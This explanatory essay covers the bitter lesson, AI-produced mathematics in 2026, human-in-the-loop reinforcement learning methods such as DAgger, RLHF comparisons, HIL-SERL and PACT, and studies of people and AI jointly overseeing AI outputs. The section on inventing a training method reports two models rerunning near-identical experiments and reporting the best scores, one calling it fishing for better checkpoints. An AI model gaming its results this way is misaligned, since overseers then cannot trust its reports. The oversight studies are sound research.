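David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton extended the argument to learning from human examples in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They add two premises:

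5. A system that learns only from human examples and human verdicts cannot get far beyond what people already know, because a judge may mark down a good idea that he or she doesn't recognise.
6. A system that acts in the world can generate its own data, which gets better as the system does, and can take its reward from measured results.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton conclude that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more.

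AlphaGo Zero supports the argument unusually directly because its makers also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. The imitating network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day.

### Where the premises hold

Cheaper computing helps only if computing is what limits the number of trials. A simulated Go game takes very little time, and losing one harms nobody. The USB robot's attempts last up to twelve seconds each. At twelve seconds, one arm would need nearly two years without a break to make 4.9 million attempts, even if resetting took no time. Faster processors would not speed up the arm. A simulator can help if it reproduces friction and bent pins accurately, but somebody has to build or train it and check it against real plugs. Drug trials are slower still, and their failures injure people.

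Sutton's contrast between hand-coded knowledge and general methods is not sharp. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had moved their ingenuity from designing features to designing the network. His main example is the convolutional network, the design that gave the game-playing agent of Dubey and colleagues one of the human players' assumptions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* states openly that AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, including how to score a finished game, a representation of the board as a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. This is much less than a library of expert openings, and Sutton would count most of it as the right sort of thing to build in. But it is still human knowledge, so "without human knowledge" in the title means without human games or strategy.

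The claim that human knowledge becomes a ceiling seems to me to run together two ways of using it.

Prior knowledge limits a learner that can never revise it, such as a system that may choose only among moves experts recommend, but it need not limit a learner that only starts from it. In Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided method, the heuristic fades out as λ rises to 1. Robots that begin with human demonstrations can end up faster than the people who taught them, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol began with human games.

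A machine that generates its own experience also needs a goal. In Go, the rules define winning. Silver and Sutton recognise that most tasks have no such rule. They propose that the user state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, which the system turns into a reward based on measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps. The system then adjusts how it combines these measurements according to how satisfied the user reports being. This gives the machine more freedom than having a human judge each action, but it still depends on a person to say what they want and to notice when the measurements no longer reflect it.

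### Mathematics in 2026

As in Go, failed attempts in mathematics harm nobody and a computer can check the result, but the space to search is far larger. The best support for the bitter lesson since AlphaGo Zero came from mathematics in May 2026, when a model disproved a prominent conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that had no special training for mathematics and no program built around it to search through proof strategies.

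On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, it states that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the key step as a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, followed the next day.

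Automatic checking makes it practical to use a model that fails on most problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and on 6 October released results on 372 of them, about 9%. About 63% of these results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The exercise would be impractical if experts had to find the successes by reading the failed attempts at the other 3,600 or so problems. Lean can check any proof written in formal language, but a person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

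People also supplied the conjectures, the earlier mathematics in the models' training data, and some of the organisation. For one proof, Scientific American reports, the prompt directed the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of that prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in enough effort. A human hint may also have narrowed the search in another case. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars into the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on closely related questions, publicly asked whether the company had followed a direction it learned of from his group's work.

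Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asks how far such success extends. The system might be a step towards general intelligence, or its results might depend on Lean and on artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify. The May result is some evidence against the second explanation because that model was not specialised, although it also worked on a precisely stated problem.

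### Solving and understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published a month before the local smoothing proof, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. When a machine produces solutions quickly, measured progress can rise without those later steps taking place.

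This is the same problem as the camera score that rewarded a plug for looking inserted, but it affects a whole profession. A Lean proof establishes that a statement is true, but it is a starting point if the goal is for people to understand why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, a specialist, describes an AI-written paper that spent pages on routine preparation and then introduced the crucial idea deep in its fourth section without comment. Yuen gained no understanding from the Lean version.

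OpenAI largely accepts the distinction. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as raw research data and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, adds that studying them would have practical value, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could put them to many other uses.

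It is less clear that this work must remain human. Yuen thought a couple more prompts might have improved the write-up, and Aaronson notes that people could also hand the understanding and application to AI if they were happy to. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb. The declaration is most convincing about what mathematicians want from mathematics. Machines may become very good at explaining, but people would still have to decide whether they value the explanation or only the answer.

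### Inventing a training method

Machine-learning research is a harder test for scale than mathematical proof, because experiments are expensive and their results are noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Their work was compared with a recent human invention, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

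On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it had already learned.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the better scores. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will, on average, score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true level, so more runs produce a more impressive result with no real progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Many trials help only when the score is reliable, as it is when Lean checks a proof, or when someone corrects for the number of tries.

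The test covers only one invention, which had already succeeded. A human team with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer might well have failed too, since most research ideas fail. Newer models did better but also fell short, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

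Other evidence from 2026 points to a larger role for machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the same model completed the later training of another model from a fairly vague prompt. This is compatible with Epoch's result, because applying known methods is easier than inventing a better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so a failure by mid-2026 models is weak evidence about how later models will perform. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

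The Decoder also reports that, according to Anthropic, people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research with Claude. But that percentage gives the same weight to choosing the next experiment as to choosing what the finished model should be for.

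## How human input changes what the machine learns

If people make only a few of the decisions in training, each one has to influence many of the learner's steps. How many it influences depends on how the algorithm uses it. For example, when an operator takes over the controls, one system trains the learner to copy the operator's movements, while another trains it to avoid the mistake that prompted the takeover. These two uses rely on different assumptions about the operator.

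| Input | What the system records | What the update does | Assumption about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration or correction | States, with the operator's action in each | Makes the policy more likely to choose those actions | Acts nearly as well as possible |
| Good/bad feedback | A state, an action and a score | Fits a model that predicts the score | Has already allowed for later consequences |
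| Comparison | Two clips and a choice | Fits a reward that makes the choice likely | Picks the better clip more often than not |
| Intervention as a penalty | The step just before the takeover | Lowers the value of the actions that led there | Takes over more often when the learner is doing badly |

### Copying the operator

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use a demonstration. For each recorded state s and operator action a, training reduces −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts this loss from 0.69 to 0.11. The update uses no reward, so it cannot teach the policy that one recorded movement was clumsier than another.

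A well-known weakness of cloning is that the demonstrations show the states a skilled operator reaches, but the finished policy has to deal with the states its own movements produce. If it pushes a plug two millimetres too far left, it may end up in a position that is not in the data. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes it further from the demonstrated states.

Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step of a 120-step attempt and, in the worst case, never recovers. An error at the first step spoils 120 steps, an error at the second spoils 119, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

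0.001 × (120 + 119 + … + 1) ≈ 7.3.

Doubling the length of the attempt roughly quadruples this figure, to 29. If the policy could recover immediately from every error, the figures for the shorter and longer attempts would be only 0.12 and 0.24.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, supplies the missing examples. The learner acts, and the operator then labels each state it reached with the action he or she would have taken there. The system adds these labels to the demonstrations, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The data soon include bad states the learner reached and the operator's actions for recovering from them. In theory, the total error then grows in proportion to the length of the attempt rather than the square of that length.

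People find it awkward to name the ideal movement for each moment in isolation. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the operator instead takes over when the robot is doing badly, and the system records the operator's actions. Both versions still copy the operator, including any faults, and more demonstrations do not always help. On the pan-flipping task, Luo and colleagues found that cloning succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

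### Predicting approval

A trainer who cannot perform a task may still recognise a good move. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, the trainer watches and presses a button for good or bad. The system fits a function H(s, a) that predicts the trainer's score h for an action in a given state. In its simplest form the update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[h − H(s, a)],

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Say the prediction for lifting a stuck plug starts at 0 and the trainer scores the lift +1. With α = 0.2, the prediction rises to 0.2, and a second press takes it to 0.36. Predictions for similar states usually rise too, so the learner can act on expected approval in places where the trainer has never pressed anything.

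The learner picks the action with the highest predicted approval and does not add up the approval it might collect later. A trainer who approves of a lift presumably knows that lifting leads to an insertion, so the score already reflects the future. Adding up approval could also bring back the problem of the corridor, where the learner collected bonuses forever. The drawback is that the learner depends on the trainer's sense of what pays off in the long run. If the trainer approves only of a slow, careful route, the learner has no reason to try a faster one. (The score also arrives after the action it refers to, so TAMER has to spread it over the preceding moments.)

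### The arithmetic of a comparison

Scores also require the trainer to keep to a consistent scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people the simpler question of which of two short clips was better. They found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

The system has to turn these choices into a reward. It starts with a neural network that predicts a reward for every step, and adds up the predictions over each clip to get totals R_A and R_B. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, then gives the probability that the operator prefers clip A:

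P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(R_A − R_B)]).

Here β is the rationality parameter. When β = 0, the operator chooses at random, and when β is large, the operator picks the option with the higher total almost every time. The loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the operator's choice.

Take two recorded insertions with predicted totals of 2 and 1, and let β = 1. The model gives a probability of 0.73 that the operator prefers the first. If the operator does, the loss is 0.31, and if the operator prefers the second, it is 1.31. Training moves the two totals apart or together in proportion to how surprising the answer was. With a step size of 0.5, the expected answer moves the totals to 2.13 and 0.87, and the surprising answer moves them to 1.63 and 1.37. (A real network changes its weights and not the totals directly, but the direction is the same.)

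With β = 3, the probability for the first clip would be 0.95 and the loss for a surprising answer 3.05, so a higher β gives each answer more weight. But the probability depends only on the product of β and the gap, so it is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether an operator is careful and sees small differences or is careless and sees large ones. Christiano and colleagues in effect set β to 1 and rescaled the rewards.

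They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The predicted probability of an answer, P, becomes 0.9P + 0.05. This never falls below 5%, so no single answer can add more than about 3.0 to the loss. The system counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards pairs the person cannot compare.

### Seven hundred comparisons

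The 2017 experiments showed that a small number of human comparisons can guide a learner through a very large number of steps. On eight simulated robot tasks, contractors who could not see the true reward compared 700 pairs of clips per task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so each task took 35 to 58 minutes of human time. The clips lasted one or two seconds each, so the contractors saw between 23 and 47 minutes of behaviour per task. Christiano and colleagues report that less than 1% of the learner's experience received feedback, which implies at least 39 hours of simulated movement.

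The reward network scored every step, including the 99% that nobody watched, and an ordinary RL algorithm trained the policy on those scores. Meanwhile, the contractors kept comparing new clips from the current policy, so if the policy found behaviour that the network scored too highly, later comparisons could correct the network. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. On some tasks the learner did better with human comparisons than with the true reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress.

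Other tasks needed more comparisons. Across all the experiments, the contractors compared between several hundred and several thousand pairs per task, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises the method for needing at least 5,500 human labels. This figure cannot describe the robot tasks and presumably refers to the Atari video games in the same experiments. The system selected pairs for which several copies of the reward network gave conflicting predictions, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

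*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes learning from comparisons as now one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Comparisons mostly teach style and preferences that are hard to measure, while tasks with checkable answers use rewards based on checking those answers.

### What an intervention teaches

Comparisons suit a learner that can practise safely while people watch clips at their own pace. On a real robot arm, the operator often has to step in, and the system needs a rule for what to learn from each intervention.

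A learner that copies a human's rescue can learn the wrong thing. *RLIF* gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have learned to avoid the situation. RLIF instead gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. With a discount factor of 0.98, a movement ten steps before the penalised one is worth about −0.82, so the learner is trained to avoid the approach that led to the rescue. The method can work even when the rescue is clumsy, as long as the operator tends to step in when the learner is doing badly.

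This is a weaker assumption than DAgger's, since people can often see that something is going wrong without knowing the best response. In simulations with imperfect operators, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger, and its lead grew as the operators got worse. But avoiding interruption is the same as doing the job only if the operator interrupts every behaviour that fails, including doing nothing.

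Later experiments suggest that a task reward is worth keeping. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a sign that the operator prefers their own action to the learner's, and moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the learner's. On a task where a robot arm presses a bell, this method succeeded every time with a task reward and 34% of the time without one. When the operator only moved the arm out of danger and made no progress on the task, success at moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52%. It fell from 66% to 30% for a rival method that relies more on imitation.

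An intervention can also give the learner both an example to copy and a penalty. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations, freezes it, and trains a second network to add corrections to its movements. The operator's actions become targets for this second network. The step just before a takeover loses 0.05 from its reward, and the two steps before that lose 0.03 and 0.018, because earlier steps are less likely to be at fault. On an easy peg-insertion task, copying the operator's actions helped more than the penalties did. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without the copying it reached only 20%.

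### HIL-SERL from start to finish

HIL-SERL, the system behind the USB robot, uses corrections in a third way. It stores them as experience and determines their value from a task reward.

The operator first steers the arm through about ten attempts, which takes around five minutes and gives roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train the image classifier that provides the reward by deciding whether an attempt has succeeded. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the learner practises on the real arm while the operator watches, ready to take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.

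The system keeps two stores of data. One starts with the demonstrations, and the other starts empty and fills with data from practice. The operator's corrections go into both, but the learner's own movements go only into the practice store. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so that practice data does not heavily outnumber human data. At ten steps a second, an hour of practice produces 36,000 steps, while thirty ten-second demonstrations contain only 3,000. If the system drew at random from a single pool, the demonstrations would make up about 8% of each batch after that hour, and their share would keep shrinking.

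Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The exception was threading a timing belt over pulleys with two arms, which took 6 hours. Averaged over all the tasks, the finished policies succeeded 100% of the time and took 5.4 seconds, while the imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds. For most tasks, the imitation policy learned by HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of what the reward adds to the same human effort. In two tasks, the pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the arm moved too fast for useful corrections, so the imitation policy learned from demonstrations alone.

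With HIL-SERL, the operator made long corrections at first, then short ones, and finally none. With HG-DAgger, which also received operator corrections, the share of time under human control did not fall consistently. Corrections were still essential to HIL-SERL on hard tasks. When two arms had to fit a panel to a car dashboard, it never succeeded without live corrections, even with 200 demonstrations.

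### How the learner passes its teacher

A cloned policy reaches its lowest possible loss when it reproduces the operator's movements exactly. HIL-SERL instead uses those movements as evidence of which actions lead to which results, and its policy can choose any movement that the value function rates above the operator's.

Discounting gives the learner a higher return when it happens to skip one of the operator's hesitations, so training favours the shorter route even though nobody demonstrated it. The value function can also connect a quick approach from one demonstration to a clean insertion from another, because the two pass through similar states. Failed attempts also help by lowering the value of the movements that caused them.

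Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this in the memory-card task by mapping the positions the arm visited. As training went on, the positions formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. In the funnel, small random changes to a movement greatly changed its estimated value, which suggests that the learner had learned which movements mattered. With HG-DAgger, the positions stayed more spread out.

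### How much to imitate

Many systems combine the two approaches. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy's loss as a weighted sum. Leaving out a term that keeps actions small, it is

−w × Q(s, π(s)) + (1 − w) × ‖π(s) − a_H‖²,

where π(s) is the learner's action, a_H is the operator's, and w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the learner pursues value alone, and at w = 0 it only imitates.

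In a simple example, the action a is a single number, the operator chooses 0, the best choice is 1, and the value of a is −(a − 1)². If the loss gives weight w to value and 1 − w to imitating the operator, it is w(a − 1)² + (1 − w)a², which is lowest at a = w. With equal weights, the learner stops halfway between the operator's action and the best one, however long it trains. Imitation helps early in training, when the value estimates are poor, but keeping its weight constant limits the learner later.

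In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this on a cable-routing task. Their method lets the policy pursue value freely within a region around the operator's actions and pulls it back only when it leaves that region. After about 70 minutes, the policy succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 45% for a version with an equally weighted imitation penalty inside the region. Each version was trained only once, so luck may account for part of the gap. On a gear-assembly task, removing even this looser limit raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time taken.

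The weight can also vary from one correction to the next. *HiFun* (Huang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction more influence when the value function assigns it a much higher value than the policy's own action. This depends on the value function being accurate, which is least likely at the start of training.

The amount of advice matters as well as its weight. Arabneydi and colleagues trained simulated drones to intercept attackers before they reached a restricted area. Drones that received advice during 10% of training learned faster and performed better than drones that received none. Raising the share to 20% improved performance further and made results vary less between runs. Drones that received advice all the time learned purely by imitation, and they did poorly in situations they had not trained on because they had never explored for themselves.

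The experiment tested nothing between 20% and 100%, so it does not show which share is best. The advisers during training were also programs, which never get tired or change their minds as people do. A share that is too high for imitation may be fine for a system that uses the data differently. In HIL-SERL, for example, half of every batch comes from the demonstration store, but training does not require the policy to copy any of it.

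### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

HIL-SERL became the standard baseline, and several groups tested their own methods against it in 2026. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in June, tested a method called PACT against it.

| New method | Tasks | HIL-SERL's success | New method's success |
|---|---|---|---|
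| OHP-RL | Pressing a bell / pushing a ball / moving a sandbag | 98% / 36% / 16% | 100% / 70% / 68% |
| PACT | Assembly: lifting a part off one peg and onto another | 10% | 62.5% |
| Res-HIL | Routing a cable and plugging it in, with two / three cameras | 0% / 0% | 88% / 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Five tasks, including picking up and inserting a plug | 0–16.7% | 91.7–100% |
| HiFun | Six tasks with many-fingered hands | 4.5% or 13.7% on average, depending on the controls used for corrections | 98.3% on average |

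These figures are far below the original 100%. In the ReF-HIL test, HIL-SERL never inserted a plug unaided, although the original system had mastered a similar task. Part of the gap may come from the tests themselves. Each group was promoting its own method, on its own robot, and probably knew how to tune that method best. Most of the tests also allowed less training time. Res-HIL limited its cable tasks to 45 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL's own USB task took 2.5 hours and its timing belt task took 6 hours. Shorter training cannot explain the whole gap, though, because on PACT's assembly task HIL-SERL trained for 143 minutes, longer than the new method's 122.

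The results also depend on the task. In the Res-HIL test, HIL-SERL succeeded 94% of the time on the harder of two peg-insertion tasks, compared with 96% for Res-HIL, and HIL-SERL was faster on all three insertion tasks. HIL-SERL struggled with long, multi-stage tasks that give a reward only at the end, where Res-HIL benefited from starting with a cloned policy that already succeeded 46% or 70% of the time. On one task, the arm had to fit a vent lid one edge first to avoid damaging the parts. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but in 16% of the tests it broke this rule by pushing the lid straight through the opening.

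Iavorskaia and colleagues also give enough detail to estimate the operator's time. Recording 100 demonstrations of the cable task took about an hour, and a policy cloned from them succeeded 80% of the time with two cameras and 92% with three. Res-HIL used 20 demonstrations, which took about 12 minutes to record, followed by up to 45 minutes of supervised practice. Its success rate was eight percentage points higher than the cloned policy's with either number of cameras, for a similar amount of the operator's time.

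### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

PACT addresses a flaw in how HIL-SERL learns from corrections. Suppose the learner tilts a plug badly, the operator takes over, and the plug goes in 20 steps after the tilt. The attempt counts as a success and earns a reward of 1. As the value spreads back through the attempt, the tilt can get a value estimate of around 0.98²⁰, or 0.67. A sensible movement that the learner has not yet turned into a success may have an estimate near zero, so training can push the policy towards repeating the tilt.

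The 0.67 is accurate in the sense that tilting the plug does lead to success as long as someone is there to rescue it. But the finished policy has to work alone. The value update is meant to account for this by using the value of the learner's own next action instead of the operator's. The operator has just prevented that action, though, so the data do not show how it would have ended. The network has to estimate its value from similar cases, and the closest one is a successful rescue. Luo and colleagues noticed a related problem and advise operators against repeatedly making long corrections that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable.

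PACT tries to find the mistake and lower its value. Before training, it fits a progress model to 20 demonstrations. The model uses the camera images and the arm's position to estimate how much of the task is complete. During practice, a drop of more than 0.045 in estimated progress within four steps marks the start of a bad stretch. The stretch ends when progress starts rising steadily again or when the operator takes over.

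PACT then compares the learner's action with the operator's at the moment of takeover. If the value function rates the learner's action higher, contrary to the operator's judgement, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets in the bad stretch, with smaller deductions for earlier steps because they are less clearly to blame. For example, if the learner's action is rated 0.70 and the operator's 0.60, the last step of the stretch loses the full 0.10, a step in the middle loses about 0.02 and the first step loses 0.005. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the operator's action.

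Across five tasks, average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the operator's share of control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On a block-insertion task, the full method reached 90% success after half an hour. It reached 60% without the value correction and 80% without the direct pull, so most of the benefit seems to come from the value correction.

Liu and colleagues also compared the estimated values in the bad stretches with the discounted rewards that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were above those rewards on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's were below them, by 0.04 to 0.15, and were further off on most tasks. PACT's estimates may still be closer to what the learner would have earned alone, because the recorded rewards include the operator's rescue and the learner would probably have done worse without it.

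The method depends on the progress model finding the right stretch. The model learns from demonstrations in which progress rises steadily from start to finish, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may estimate progress wrongly in tasks with repeated or backward movements. A plug that has slipped off the socket has to move away before it can go in, and PACT might penalise that movement.

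## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

The corrections in HIL-SERL and PACT train a policy that will eventually work by itself. If a person instead stays to share the decisions of a finished system, the test is complementarity: the pair has to beat the better of the two alone. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The person and the machine make mistakes on different cases.
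2. Someone, or some program, can tell which of them to trust on each case.
3. Working together does not spoil the judgement of either.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If both misjudge the same connectors, neither can correct the other. If their mistakes differ but nobody can tell which answer is right, choosing between them is a guess. If the person looks at the machine's answer first and adopts it, the pair has only the machine's judgement.

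### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measure how much a person and a machine could gain by working together. They call the share of cases where only the person is right the "opportunity", and the share where only the machine is right the "risk". A router is a rule that decides whose answer to use in each case. A perfect router picks a right answer whenever the person or the machine has one.

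Their 416 raters, recruited online, answered 3,957 questions from eight datasets about overseeing AI. Some asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and others whether a model's last message was deceptive. For each question, three people worked alone and three more worked under each of two kinds of AI assistance, which makes 35,613 judgements in all. The most common answer among the three counted as the human answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the machine, the results for unaided people were:

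| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The perfect router scores 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Subtracting the 15.5-point risk gives the people's own accuracy, 62.5%. The most a router can gain over the better of the two is the smaller of opportunity and risk, here 12.7 points. If the risk were zero, people would be right wherever the machine was, so the machine would add nothing.

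A human and a machine together can sometimes do better than a perfect router, which only picks between their two answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may settle on an answer that neither member first proposed. In Zhang and Bareinboim's clinic example, the machine gained by reversing the physician's choices, which a router could not do.

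### How far the mistakes overlap

Questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for the machine too. If the mistakes in the table were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347, or 13.0%, of the questions. The actual figure is 22.0%, which reduces the opportunity by nine points. If the mistakes were independent, the opportunity would be 21.7% and the perfect router would score 87.0%.

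Human errors correlated less with Sonnet's (0.41) than those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash did (0.60). People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, so a less accurate judge can be the more useful partner.

On the household-robot tasks with clearly specified actions, people were more cautious than Sonnet. They refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted.

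These figures describe tasks that Shi and colleagues chose because machines still fail at them. Shi and colleagues required a screening model to score below 70%, and they most often rejected a benchmark because models had nearly mastered it. For example, a model scored 95.8% at finding hidden flaws in code, which leaves a person little to correct. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also no longer leading models when the raters worked in July and August 2026.

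People and the model were less evenly matched in an earlier experiment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about facts, long documents, reasoning and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions and people on 49.9%, and only people were right on 8.9%. A perfect router would therefore score 77.8%, almost the same as in the later experiment, but the risk, the share of questions only the model got right, is about 28%. A router that sent questions to people at random would lose about three right answers for each one it gained.

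### Choosing whom to trust

A real router has no record of which answers are right, so it must rely on signals such as the model's confidence. It can prompt the model for a confidence rating, or repeat the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, adjustment and human-machine pairing. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better party alone.

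The result is slightly better when all the held-out questions are pooled. Routing between Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, while a perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

However, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for agreement among the human raters is 64%. A router also needs an estimate of whether the person is likely to be right, because sending them a question the machine would get wrong helps only if they answer it correctly.

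Confident mistakes are especially hard to catch. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule chose the side whose answers agreed more and gave ties to the machine, so it discarded all 39 human corrections. With Gemini, one of the fitted rules chose the machine for every question and missed all 418 available corrections.

Xu and colleagues had much the same difficulty. Their best router reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. They estimated that an experiment of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may be luck. The router kept the model's answer on at least 93% of questions. On the deception questions, where people could have helped most, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

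### What advice does to the person's judgement

If routing between separate answers achieves so little, an alternative is to show people the machine's work and let them decide. Shi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, Sonnet gave up to three answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

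People's overall accuracy hardly changed: it was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided and only 20.6% of the time with its candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. People became more accurate on the questions the model got right, by 7.3 and 11.5 points, which hid these losses in the overall figures.

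When a person and a machine work together, people's accuracy on the questions the machine gets wrong matters more than their overall accuracy. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of questions. People who saw the candidate answers got 20.6% of those right, or 7.1% of all questions, down from 12.7% without the candidate answers. This lowered a perfect router's score from 78.0% to 72.4%, although people's own accuracy changed by less than a point.

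Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies each case by whether the person's first judgement, the machine's advice and the final decision are right. Over-reliance is harmful when a person whose first judgement was right follows wrong advice. The opposite fault is ignoring right advice after starting out wrong. The pair beats the machine alone only if the person corrects more of the machine's errors than they introduce new ones.

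Across seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting a machine because it is much stronger overall. They also find that a person and a machine can still benefit from working together despite some over-reliance, if their mistakes differ enough.

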